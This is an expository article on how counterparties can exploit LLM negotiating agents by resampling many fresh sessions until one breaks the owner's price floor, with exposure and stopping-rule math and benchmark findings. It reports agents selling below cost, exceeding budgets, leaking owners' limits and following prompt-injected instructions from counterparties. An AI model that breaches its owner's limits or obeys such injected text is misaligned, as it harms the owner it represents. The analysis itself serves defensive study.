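# Resampling a negotiating AI agent: many parallel sessions, one kept deal

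## What it means to resample a negotiation

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or a firm, its owner. Many recent ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Some shops already use them. TweakTown's *'AI Negotiation' chatbot Nibble helps shoppers save money* reported that in 2024 a customer of an online mattress shop found a "Negotiate" button beside "Add to Cart" and got 8% off by haggling with a chatbot called Nibble. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents of 69 employees of that AI company traded their owners' belongings and closed 186 deals in the market that counted, without any owner approving them beforehand.

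The counterparty is the person or program that bargains against the agent. A session is one negotiation, from the first message to a deal or a walk-away, and in the simplest set-up the agent remembers nothing of earlier sessions. Resampling means that the counterparty repeats the same negotiation in fresh sessions and keeps only the best result. This can get the counterparty a better deal because the agent may give different answers to the same request. There appears to be no published experiment in which one buyer does this at scale to one language-model seller, so concern about resampling rests on measurements of bargaining and inference from other settings.

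### Where the randomness comes from

The owner of a seller's agent writes instructions that the model receives before the buyer's first message. These typically include the product, the list price and a price floor, the lowest price the owner permits. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) gave their seller's agent a minimum price and told it that this was "absolute", because in earlier trials the agents had compromised on the minimum and sometimes treated it as a target. With the stronger wording, the agents did so only in very rare cases. Because the floor is only text that the model reads, it makes a lower price unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

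The model then writes its reply piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw, such as one that leads to a first counteroffer of 970 instead of 985, affects everything after it. The final price of a session is therefore also a random draw, from a distribution that nobody specified. Deng and colleagues fixed the seller's cost at 1,000 and the buyer's value at 1,100, and their sample conversations end at 1,100, at 1,000 and with no deal, although some of that variation comes from the buyer, which was also a model.

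One invented seller will serve as the example throughout. Its list price is 1,000, its floor is 900 and each unit costs the owner 800. In 99 sessions out of 100 the agent settles near 940, with prices that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. In the remaining session it settles at 600. A price of 940 is a discount, a price cut within the owner's limit. The deal at 600 is a concession, meaning a deal on terms outside that limit: it lies 300 below the floor and loses the owner 200 on the unit. The concession rate, written p, is the probability that one session ends in a concession, here 1%. (Ordinary sessions add almost nothing to it, since the floor lies four standard deviations below 940 and such a session crosses it about three times in 100,000.)

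On average the agent sells at 936.60 and earns 136.60 a unit, which looks healthy. A rate of 1% is also plausible. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that nine language models bargaining over real products sold below wholesale cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases, depending on the model. Those models are now old, and the tests included buyers whose budgets were below the seller's cost.

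### Five premises

For resampling to pay, five things have to be true of the agent, the counterparty and the rules of the sale.

| Premise | In the example | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Results vary between sessions | Most sessions end near 940, a few at 600 | How much the same agent's deals differ between sessions |
| The counterparty can start afresh, unrecognised | The agent treats a hundredth visit as a first visit | Limiting how many sessions one counterparty gets |
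| The counterparty can keep one deal and drop the others | The buyer pays 600 once and owes nothing on the offers of 940 | Price limits, consistent offers and undoing a deal |
| A further session costs less than it is expected to gain | A 1% chance of saving 340 is worth 3.40, and a session costs less | The best deal among N sessions and when a buyer stops |
| Sessions are close to independent | A session that ends at 940 leaves the next one's chance at 1% | The power law in best-of-N attacks and how far it applies to bargaining |

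A new chat does not guarantee a fresh start. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests personal assistants that keep notes on their users. Between chats, its test software clears the conversation history, planning notes and temporary tool results, but preserves the user's profile and the agent's memory profile. A seller's agent that kept a profile of each customer could carry an earlier refusal into the next session. The buyer would then need a new account, and perhaps a new payment card or address, for later sessions to resemble the first.

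A buyer can resample a negotiation without being able to cancel deals. If he wants the price of 600, he can decline each offer near 940, open another session, and accept 600 when it comes. If he gives up, he can still pay about 940 in a last session, as long as the shop is still willing to deal with him. Cancellation matters to a buyer who accepts several deals first and chooses among them later.

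In an experiment with its employees, Anthropic ran four independent copies of a market at the same time, and only one determined which goods changed hands. Participants saw all four results and ranked them from best to worst, but their ranking had no effect on which copy was real. A resampling buyer, by contrast, sees the results first and can keep the one it prefers.

The effort of haggling used to protect sellers, because few people will spend an afternoon on twenty phone calls to save a few dollars. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how the columnist asked Meta's assistant Muse for a cheaper internet plan, and Muse offered to phone the provider itself and ask for the retention team. Once software makes the calls, another attempt takes only some computing time and whatever delay the buyer can tolerate.

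### Exposure

Exposure is the probability that a counterparty with N sessions gets at least one concession. It follows from p in three steps. A single session ends without a concession with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the result of another once p is known, the probability that all N end without a concession is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one concession has occurred, so

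exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, exposure is 9.6% after 10 sessions, 63.4% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. It passes 50% at the 69th session. A buyer needs 100 sessions on average to get the first concession, but more than a third of buyers who ran 100 sessions would leave with nothing better than an ordinary discount.

The same arithmetic turns up wherever an attacker can retry. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of language models that solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep programs out), applies it to a solver with a limited number of attempts. The study treats attempts as independent trials with the same success probability only after fixing the prompt and sampling settings and switching off memory and tools. It separately measures what happens when the solver can review its failures and change its approach, because the formula doesn't cover that case. The formula also doesn't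 cover a buyer who learns between sessions which arguments work. His p rises with each session, so a calculation from the starting value will underestimate his overall chance of success.

Independence can also fail in the other direction. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same messages, a buyer who repeated himself word for word would get the same result in all N sessions, and his exposure would stay at p. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between this and full independence, and the numbers above depend heavily on where.

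It is also hard to infer p from exposure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attempts to make a model answer harmful requests, found by manual inspection that about 42% of 50 requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. The study warns that this figure does not estimate the chance of success per attempt. Fifty requests that each succeed 0.54% of the time would produce it, and so would 21 requests that always succeed and 29 that never do. In the second case, another 100 attempts would not raise the figure. When p varies across requests, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls more slowly than the formula predicts, and under the assumptions of *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) it follows a power law.

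### Other ways to get better terms

Buyers have always had means of improving a price, and three of them are easy to confuse with resampling.

A buyer can keep pressing the agent within one session, but each reply then depends on the whole conversation so far, including the agent's own refusals, so another message is not another independent draw. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants that had to follow a rule favouring certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. They repeated each request 25 times. When an assistant had obeyed the rule in its first answer and the user asked it to double-check, it kept that answer 80% to 100% of the time. Assistants that had broken the rule often corrected themselves after the same question, which suggests that a buyer who gets a lucky concession should accept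 it and end the conversation.

Pressure can still move an agent, though its effect may level off early. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested whether models keep to constraints while developing ideas over several turns. Under pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite broke a constraint it could still recall in 42.1% of runs after one turn, 78.9% after two and 86.8% after five. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21.1%.

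Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, is a case of buyers pressing an agent over a longer period. Anthropic reported in 2025 that employees had talked the model into numerous discount codes over Slack, the company's chat system. Anthropic also said that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the project's second phase. The employees dealt with one agent in a standing channel, where it could in principle recognise them. A resampling buyer relies on being a stranger to the agent in each session, and can reuse whichever argument worked best before.

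Training a program to beat the agent is a different and more expensive project. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a language-model seller on 802 products. They rewarded it for the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, and penalised it for offers above its budget. The trained buyer captured more of that gap than models over ten times its size, and its skill carried over to stronger sellers it had not met in training. Such a buyer does better in its first session with a new seller, whereas a resampling buyer needs no skill and gains only through repetition.

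Training a buyer and resampling a negotiation can both exploit a seller's rare mistakes. Liu and colleagues had their software intercept any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so that the buyer could not learn to exploit what they call "hallucinated" concessions. They evidently expected that a buyer with thousands of practice sessions would find these mistakes and build its strategy on them. Outside a laboratory, a trained buyer could also resample.

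Comparing different sellers is ordinary shopping. One supplier may have lower costs or too much stock, and a buyer can use its offer as leverage against another. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running an online business, the buying agent can probe one supplier's lowest price and hold it in reserve while it bargains with the next. The agent can also return to the same supplier, which comes close to resampling. Each new session with a supplier starts from a new random seed, but the supplier's private minimum stays the same and the software never accepts less. Repeated visits can therefore bring the buyer's best price down towards the minimum but not below it. If the seller in the running example worked this way, the buyer could hope for a price between 940 and 900 but could not get 600. That seller's floor is only an instruction to the model, whereas the simulation enforces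 the floor in the software around the model.

### When the buyer's agent is the target

The argument also applies when the buyer has the agent. A buyer's agent has a limit too, the highest price its owner will pay, usually written as a line in its instructions. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buyer's prompt allows it to accept an offer only if it does not exceed that limit, but agents do not always comply with such limits. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models acting as buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases. These rates are averages over many products and budgets, and each combination ran only once, so they do not give the concession rate of any single negotiation.

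Suppose a firm's purchasing agent is allowed to pay up to 1,000 for a part but accepts 1,300 once in a hundred sessions. A supplier can ask for 1,300 every time and leave whenever the agent refuses. The exposure formula still applies, with p as the probability that the agent overpays. In practice, the supplier has trouble getting the sessions, because a buyer's agent usually opens the conversation and may stop after one purchase. A purchasing agent that answers unsolicited bids loses that protection, particularly if one supplier can bid under several names.

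## How much the same agent's deals differ between sessions

A buyer who resamples the invented seller relies on its ordinary prices scattering around 940 and on it selling at 600 about once in a hundred sessions. Bargaining experiments with real models give some evidence of such scatter but much less of rare sessions with very low prices. Most run each negotiation once and average over many products, so they measure how deals vary between different negotiations rather than between repeats of the same one, which is the variation a resampling buyer needs.

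### Four sources of variation

Random sampling of words is the most obvious source. A setting called temperature controls it: at zero the software takes the likeliest word at every step, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. (The setting also affects best-of-N attacks, in which someone repeats a request to a model until one answer breaks its rules.)

Sessions may differ even when the owner sets the temperature to zero, because the computation is not exactly repeatable. Servers usually process many users' requests together, and the mix can change tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. Liu (2026) warns in *Faithful Delegates?* that the software used to run the study's models does not reproduce a session exactly, even from the same random seed.

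Deals also differ because the counterparty's messages vary between sessions. A buyer may open at 700 in one session and 850 in the next, or plead in one and threaten in the other, and the agent's replies depend on these messages.

Finally, an agent may bargain well over mattresses and badly over sofas. This source of variation disappears when a buyer repeats one negotiation, so a buyer who wants a mattress gains nothing from the agent's weakness on sofas. A reseller who will take any product with a margin could look for products on which the agent bargains badly, but the exposure formula does not describe a search across different negotiations.

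### One negotiation, sixty times

The closest match to resampling by a buyer comes from Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. They ran the same sale 60 times for every ordered pair of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1). The object cost the seller 40, and the buyer valued it at 60. They mostly discuss average prices, such as the 41 that GPT-4 paid as a buyer, but they also describe a mistake that appeared in only some games. GPT-3.5 was told to sell the object and that it had cost 40 to produce. In 20% of its games, it merged the two and took its goal to be a sale at exactly 40. The instructions were the same in every game, so this is variation between sessions of the same negotiation, and it costs the owner the whole profit.

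The same models also played a game in which one side proposes how to split 100 dollars and the other accepts, refuses or makes a counteroffer. The opening offers of both Claude models clustered around 10 and around 50, while GPT-4's were mostly near 50. The average Claude offer would fall between the two clusters, where there were few offers. A counterparty who is offered 10 can close the session and start another in the hope of being offered 50.

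Bianchi and colleagues came close to measuring GPT-4's chance of acceptance directly by offering it each amount from 0 to 10 units, 20 times per amount. In the classical game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, GPT-4 accepted practically every positive amount every time. They then added a turn, so that GPT-4 made a first proposal and decided whether to accept the other side's counteroffer. A refusal still left both sides with nothing, so the sensible choice was the same, but GPT-4 now accepted lower amounts less often. A buyer can resample a low offer that succeeds in some trials and fails in others.

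These models date from 2023, and the samples are too small to reliably show rare events. A concession with a 1% chance of occurring in each trial has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 trials and a 55% chance of not appearing in 60. The invented seller would have about a 45% chance of completing both tests without a sale at 600.

### Many negotiations, once each

Larger studies usually spread their sessions over many situations. Zhu and colleagues, whose rates of below-cost sales made a concession rate of 1% plausible, ran each combination of 50 products and five buyer budgets once for every pair of models. The model o4-mini sold below cost in 0.31% of cases overall, and only when the buyer's budget was lower than the seller's cost. If the five budgets count equally in the average, its rate in those cases was about 1.5%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of those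 cases, against 7.91% overall.

This is a difference between scenarios, but a buyer can partly choose the scenario. The seller's instructions did not include the buyer's budget, so the seller could learn it only from the conversation. A rich buyer who bargains like a poor one could presumably face the higher rate. The lowest rates may be less reliable, because another language model, GPT-4o, determined the deal prices from the conversations, and a few errors could account for a good part of 0.31%.

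Stronger models rarely broke their limits in TERMS-Bench, a test from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A program decides the counterpart's prices, and a language model only puts them into words. Each of 13 models negotiated 1,800 times, with 25 different episodes for every combination of role, opening side, situation and type of counterpart. In 600 of these episodes no price suited both sides, so any agreement meant that the agent had gone past its limit. Twelve models never agreed in these episodes, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed in one (0.17%).

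Those figures apply to ordinary pressure. One version of the counterpart plays hardball, but none searches for the argument that works best on a particular agent and reuses it. Zhang and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and ran each model once in each of 600 different situations, which removes most of the randomness that resampling exploits.

The headline results are means with 95% intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 captured an average of 69.4% of the gap between the two sides' limits, plus or minus 1.4 points, over 1,200 episodes in which a deal was possible. If that is the usual interval for a mean, the standard deviation across episodes was about 25 points. But the episodes differed in how wide the gap was and how urgently the counterpart wanted a deal, so this figure doesn't show how much the agent's share would vary if the same negotiation were repeated.

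A Salesforce study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. A language model played both sides of a car purchase with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition, drew new private preferences for both sides in each trial, and reported means and standard errors. One plot shows every agreed deal as a point, so the reader can see the worst results for either side, but each point comes from a different pair of preferences.

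The paper by Cosentino and colleagues does contain something like a repeated batch. Two of its conditions match on every setting they list: neither side knows the other's preferences, and neither has to write out a trade plan. The average scores were nearly the same, at 0.650 for the buyer in both conditions and 0.446 and 0.450 for the seller. An owner who saw only these averages would miss that 13% of trials ended without a deal in one condition and 5% in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.

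### Replays against a fixed counterparty

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench test comes closer to a controlled repetition. An agent bargains for one person over things like refunds, hospital bills and used goods. The counterparty's offers follow fixed rules, so the same moves and disclosures by the agent always get the same terms. Each of 252 situations appears in seven versions that differ only in the counterparty's tactics. Across 17 models, the share of episodes ending in a deal worse than the person's limit ranged from 1% to 26%.

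That is much higher than in TERMS-Bench, and differences between the two tests could explain it. Liu used openly available models, including very small ones, and switched off their extended reasoning where possible, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave each model its highest reasoning setting. In 30% of Liu's situations, the owner also tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 15% lay beyond the new limit, and most of these would have satisfied the old one. Part of the concession rate therefore comes from situations in which the agent has to notice a change.

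Liu then reran two models on the full test with two more random seeds. The score was the share of scenarios where the agent reached the right outcome without breaching its duties to the owner. Qwen3.5-9B scored 30%, 30% and 29%, and Gemma-4-E4B scored 54%, 54% and 56%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

These totals look very stable, but the outcomes of individual scenarios could still vary a lot between runs. If Gemma had an independent 54% chance of success in every scenario on every run, its total over 1,435 scenarios would vary between runs by only about 1.3 points, which is what Liu measured. If every scenario always ended the same way, the total would not vary at all. Three runs are too few to tell how close Gemma is to either extreme. Liu plans to release the logs, which would let anyone count how many scenarios changed outcome between seeds.

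Results varied more on smaller sets of scenarios. One of the seven tactics is prompt injection, in which the counterparty's message contains an instruction aimed at the agent, for example to confirm a passport number for a supposed compliance check. Qwen3.5-9B followed such instructions in 57% of cases in the first run and in 46% and 47% in the other two.

Fixed rules on the other side also make it possible to price a single sentence. Liu attached one line to the agent's first message, stating the worst terms the owner would accept, and replayed the scenarios. Gemma-4-E4B lost 0.30 of the range between the owner's limit and the best achievable terms, measured over 609 pairs in which both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already disclosed the limit. Qwen3.5-4B lost 0.32 over 344 pairs. (The simulated counterparty exploits a disclosed limit fully, which Liu notes is harsher than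 what current models do.)

A counterparty could plausibly profit from random variation in an agent's wording. Gemma-4-E4B stated its owner's limit in 12%, 12% and 11% of episodes in the three runs. If the chance is similar each time the same negotiation is repeated, a counterparty would need eight or nine sessions on average to learn the limit. It could then use the limit in every later session, even if the agent remembers nothing from earlier ones.

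The studies differ most in how often they repeated an identical negotiation.

| Study | Runs of an identical negotiation | What the headline results show about spread |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60 per ordered pair of models | Distribution of opening offers, average prices |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 | Share of limit breaches by model and budget |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1, at temperature zero | Means with 95% intervals |
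| Cosentino and colleagues | 1, with new preferences each time | Means with standard errors, a plot of all deals |
| Liu | 1, and 3 for two models | Rates with 95% intervals, totals per seed |
| Anthropic | 4 markets, 2 of them with the same model throughout | Average price gaps between models |

### What the counterparty's words change

A resampling buyer can vary his wording between sessions, and several of these experiments show that the counterparty's behaviour shifts the result. The opening price seems to matter a great deal. In 100 games between two copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the first price and the final one, where 1 means that the two always rise together. However, the seller made the first offer in those games, and its cost varied between 20 and 40. A high cost would raise both prices even if the opening price had no influence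 of its own.

The Salesforce study partly answers this objection. In 123 trials over the same type of car, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. Nobody assigned the opening prices at random, so the result is a correlation. If the opening price does affect the final price, a buyer who speaks first can test a range of opening prices over many sessions and keep whichever works.

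Liu isolated the effect of wording because four of the seven tactics change the counterparty's language but not its concessions. Prompt injection raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 points compared with a cooperative counterparty in the same situations. False urgency raised it by 1 point, and an invented legal or policy limit did not change it. In TERMS-Bench, the agents' share of the gap fell by between 0.9 and 6.3 points when the counterpart's messages carried signals of its mood and intentions, even though those signals should have helped the agents. Judging by these results, most rephrasing has little effect, but a few kinds of message have a large one, and a buyer can find out which by running many sessions.

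In a game of splitting 100 dollars, Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 player to be cunning and to insult its opponent. That player came out ahead in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed around 49 dollars, about the same as without the instruction, because other games broke down and left both sides with nothing. Someone with a single session therefore has little reason to use the tactic, while someone with many can ignore the breakdowns and keep one of the wins.

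The average does not show this advantage, and it may miss others. When Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and changed the buyer's model, the average discount varied by only 2.6 points. When they kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer and changed the seller's model, it varied by 14.9 points. The seller's model therefore affected the average discount far more than the buyer's did, but these figures do not show which buyers got the best single deals.

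### The same market, four times

Anthropic's Project Deal provides field evidence from four parallel markets. In two, every participant had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing the two all-Opus markets would show how much prices differ when the same agents have the same goods, owners and instructions, but the main findings concern the gap between the two models.

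Those findings still indicate how much individual deals varied between markets. For the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, at a median price of $12. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. That $27 gap is about ten times Opus's average advantage, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain all of it. A ruby sold for $65 in one market, where the Opus agent asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, and for $35 in another, where the Haiku agent asked for $40 and then accepted less. Anthropic picked both cases as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of the typical difference.

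Whether an item sold at all also varied. If each of the 186 deals in the market that counted covered one item, at least 25 of those items sold in none of the other three markets, since only 161 items sold more than once across the four markets. Random wording was only one reason. Agents also had limited budgets, so an early purchase affected which later ones were possible. A buyer who opens separate sessions with a single shop would see less of this variation, unless the shop's stock or prices changed in the meantime.

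### An agent that always concedes

Resampling relies on variation between sessions, so it adds nothing against an agent that gives way every time. One reference agent in Liu's test is a simple program that accepts the first offer, and it got a deal worse than the owner's limit in 99% of scenarios. Neither this program nor its counterparty's rules involve chance, so replaying a scenario would presumably give the same result. One session would therefore be enough in 99% of scenarios, and no number of identical sessions would produce such a deal in the other 1%. GPT-4 came close to giving way every time when it accepted almost any positive amount in the classical splitting game.

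Repetition raises the chance of a concession by exposure minus p, where p is the agent's concession rate in a single session. With 100 independent sessions, this increase is about 1 point for an agent with a rate of 0.01% and 62 points for one with a rate of 1%. It peaks at about 94 points when p is near 4.5%, then falls to 50 points at a rate of 50% and to zero at 100%. An owner would notice within a few test sessions that an agent concedes half the time, but resampling makes the greatest difference for agents that fail rarely enough to pass a short test.

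An agent that behaves the same way in every session can also be firm. The reference agents that lowered their demands by a fixed percentage, or did not lower them at all, never agreed to terms beyond the owner's limit, but they lost most of the deals they could have had. A buyer can still vary his offers between sessions to learn how such an agent responds, but repeating the same offers will not get him a better deal by chance.

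A language model's deals may vary less between sessions than its randomness suggests. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared four models with human negotiators. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, aimed for fixed points whatever their bargaining power, and showed little diversity of strategy. If an agent settles at almost the same price in every session, a buyer with a hundred sessions does little better than a buyer with one. But the finding describes typical behaviour, and a seller that settles near 940 in 99 sessions and at 600 in one would also look like an agent with a fixed point.

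## The best deal among N sessions and when a buyer stops

The price a resampling buyer pays depends on his exposure, how low the concessions go, and the prices offered in ordinary sessions.

### The lowest of N prices

Let F(x) be the probability that one session ends at a price of x or less. For the invented seller, F(930) is about 17%: ordinary sessions at or below 930 account for nearly 16 points, and the rare sessions at 600 add one more. The lowest of N prices is above x only if every one of them is. For independent sessions, the steps that led to the exposure formula then give

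probability that the lowest of N prices is x or less = 1 − (1 − F(x))^N

With ten sessions, the buyer's chance of an offer of 930 or less rises from 17% to 84%. Just below the price floor of 900, F(x) is practically equal to p, and the formula turns back into the one for exposure. (A supplier who resamples a buyer's agent wants the highest price instead, and the probability that the highest of N prices is x or less is F(x)^N.)

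With probability 0.99^N, no session ends at 600, and the buyer's best offer is the lowest of N ordinary prices. Otherwise, the best offer is 600. The lowest of ten ordinary prices averages 924.6, so the average best price after ten sessions is 0.9044 × 924.6 + 0.0956 × 600 = 893.6.

The table compares this seller with two others that have the same average ordinary price. One has the same scatter around 940 but never collapses to 600. The other always picks a price between 900 and 980, with every price equally likely.

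| Sessions | Normal scatter only | Evenly spread, 900 to 980 | Normal scatter, 1% of sessions at 600 | Chance of getting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940.0 | 940.0 | 936.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 924.6 | 907.3 | 893.6 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 914.9 | 900.8 | 715.3 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 907.6 | 900.1 | 600.0 | 99.996% |

Buyers who run 100 sessions pay 715 on average, but hardly any pay that price. About 63% pay 600 and the others pay around 915. The average is still the right figure for the owner's accounts. It falls below his cost of 800 once a buyer runs 47 sessions, so the agent on average loses money on that buyer, though it earns 136.60 a unit from buyers who run only one session.

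Ordinary variation in haggled prices gains the buyer little because very low prices are rare in a normal distribution. On average, the lowest of N prices is somewhat less than √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. For 100 sessions, that bound is 3.03 and the actual average is 2.51. The gain grows so slowly with N that going from 100 sessions to 1,000 saves the buyer only 7.30 more on average. To reach the floor of 900 through this variation alone, the buyer would need more than 30,000 sessions on average.

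George Stigler calculated in *The Economics of Information* (1961) that if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest price among n sellers averages 1/(n + 1). He added that more searching brings diminishing returns whatever the distribution of prices. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) credit the paper with introducing search theory, the branch of economics that studies how long to keep looking for a better offer.

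Returns also diminish for the seller with rare collapses, but very slowly. The probability that session N + 1 produces the first concession is p(1 − p)^N, which shrinks by only 1% with each session. The hundredth session is still more than a third as likely as the first to produce that concession, whereas the gain from ordinary scatter is almost gone after twenty or thirty sessions.

### The stopping rule

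Suppose the buyer has an offer that he can still accept later. Another session helps him only if it ends at a lower price. The expected improvement is the average amount by which a new price would undercut his offer, counting the improvement as zero when the price is no lower. He should continue while the expected improvement exceeds the cost of a session.

For a buyer who already holds a deal at 915, one more session has a 1% chance of a collapse that saves 315, which adds 3.15 to the average saving. An ordinary session ends below 915 only about six times in a thousand, usually by a few units, which adds 0.02. One more session therefore saves this buyer 3.17 on average, nearly all of it from collapses. For a buyer who holds a deal at 940, the average saving is 7.35, and more than half comes from ordinary sessions.

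Stigler's searcher decides in advance how many sellers to ask. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) covers a more general problem, in which a searcher can look at several sources one at a time, each with its own fee and distribution of rewards. The best strategy is a reservation price rule. For each source, the searcher calculates the value at which the expected improvement from looking there equals the fee, and he stops once his best find beats that value for every source he has not yet tried. A buyer who resamples one seller has, in effect, an unlimited number of identical sources, so he needs only one reservation price and accepts the first offer at or below it.

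| Cost of a session | Buyer accepts any price up to | Sessions on average | Buyers who end up paying 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 100 | practically all |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 99.7% |
| 3.40 | 923 | 19 | 19% |
| 5 | 934 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 945 | 1.5 | 1.5% |

The acceptance price also equals the buyer's average total spending on the product and the sessions. If each session costs 1, on average he runs 100 sessions and pays 600 for the product, 700 in total.

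If each session costs less than 3, the buyer turns down every ordinary discount and waits for the collapse. At 5, he takes a slightly better discount than usual after three or four tries. Even a small cost that the seller adds to each attempt could therefore matter a great deal if it falls between 3 and 5. Software sessions probably cost much less than that. If one costs 0.10, a buyer with an offer of 915 gains on average from another session whenever the chance of a sale at 600 exceeds 1 in 3,150. The lowest rate of below-cost sales that Zhu and colleagues measured, 0.31%, is about ten times higher, although it averages over many products and the concessions may have been smaller than a drop to 600.

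Delay also counts as a cost. The lecture slides *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) give the condition for a searcher who values a reward less the later it comes. In terms of prices, he is indifferent between stopping and going on when

cost of a session = β × expected improvement − (1 − β) × (value of the product to him − price he holds)

where β is the share of value that survives the wait for one session. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, derives what amounts to the same equation for a job seeker who decides which wage to accept. If the product is worth 1,000 to the buyer and each session costs him 1% of its value in delay, the gain at 915 falls from 3.17 to about 2.29. At 5% the gain is negative and he should buy at once. Resampling thus suits a buyer who doesn't need the product soon or can run sessions quickly.

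The rule assumes the buyer knows the distribution of prices, but he usually wouldn't. He has to estimate p from his own sessions and may give up on an agent that would have conceded in the next one.

### Many sellers and one deadline

Sometimes a buyer has no time to run sessions one after another. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, study a platform that has accepted a customer's order and must find a supplier within a single time window. It opens sessions with several sellers at once and gives all its agents the same price cap, the most they may pay. (In the title, "concession" means offering a higher price to make a deal more likely.) Each seller has a private minimum price, drawn independently from the same distribution, and accepts if the cap is at or above it, which happens with probability q.

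Writing N for the number of sessions and b for the cap, the expected profit is

(V + L + δ − b) × S − L − κN − δNq, with S = 1 − (1 − q)^N

V is the value of a filled order, L the loss from an unfilled one, κ the cost of a session, and δ the cost of each acceptance beyond the one the buyer needs. S is the chance that at least one seller accepts, and it has the same form as exposure, with q in place of p.

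In the reference case, the average seller's minimum is 1, a filled order is worth 1.4, an unfilled one loses 0.2, each session costs 0.01 and each surplus deal costs 0.05. The best plan contacts 13 of the 20 eligible sellers with a cap of 0.648. Each accepts with probability 0.161, so the chance that at least one accepts is 0.898, and the expected profit is 0.465. A buyer limited to one session would need to raise his cap to about 1.04 to get an acceptance probability of 0.539, and his expected profit would be 0.092.

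Xu and Zhu prove that the best cap never rises as sessions are added, provided that each increase in the chance of acceptance costs more than the last. A higher cap makes the buyer pay more on every order he fills, but it saves an order only if all the other sessions fail, which becomes less likely as their number grows. So with many sessions, the buyer can make each seller a low offer and rely on one of them accepting.

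The number of sessions worth running is also limited. At a fixed cap, each new session adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. In the reference case, the buyer gains about 0.0016 from the thirteenth session and would lose about the same amount from a fourteenth.

Duplicate deals make up much of that cost. The plan with 13 sessions produces an average of 2.1 acceptances per order, but the buyer needs only one. The surplus costs him 0.06, nearly half as much as the sessions. In a simulation of a million orders in a similar market, two or more sellers accepted in about 65% of cases. When Xu and Zhu raised the cost of a surplus deal from nothing to 0.20, the best number of sessions fell from 15 to 9. When they raised the cost of a session from 0.001 to 0.06, the best number fell from 20 to 4.

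A wider spread of sellers' minimum prices raises the buyer's profit if he aims for an acceptance probability below one half, and lowers it if he aims higher. The buyer with 13 sessions benefits because a wider spread includes more sellers with unusually low minimums. Across 1,944 invented markets, a buyer restricted to one session gave up an average of 0.016 in profit when minimum prices varied least and 0.300 when they varied most. Likewise, a persistent buyer facing the invented seller gains mainly from the sessions at 600.

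These results come from formulas and simulations that didn't use a language model. Xu and Zhu also assume that the buyer pays his cap whenever somebody accepts, whereas a resampling buyer takes the lowest price offered.

### Correlation between sessions

Xu and Zhu then dropped the assumption that sellers' minimum prices are independent. In a market with slightly more varied prices, a plan with 14 sessions and an acceptance probability of 0.151 earns 0.519 if the minimum prices are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.7 and each seller's own chance of accepting stays the same, the plan earns 0.042. A buyer who knew about the correlation would contact 4 sellers, offer enough for an acceptance probability of 0.363, and earn 0.169.

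The average number of acceptances stays at about 2.1 in both markets, but acceptances bunch together when sellers are correlated. On some orders most sellers accept and the buyer has to cancel many deals, while on many others none accept.

In the model by Xu and Zhu, a seller's minimum price stays fixed during the order, so a second session with the same seller and cap would only repeat the first answer. A language-model agent can give a new answer when the buyer resamples it, but all the sessions share the same model, instructions and product, so anything unusual about these affects every result.

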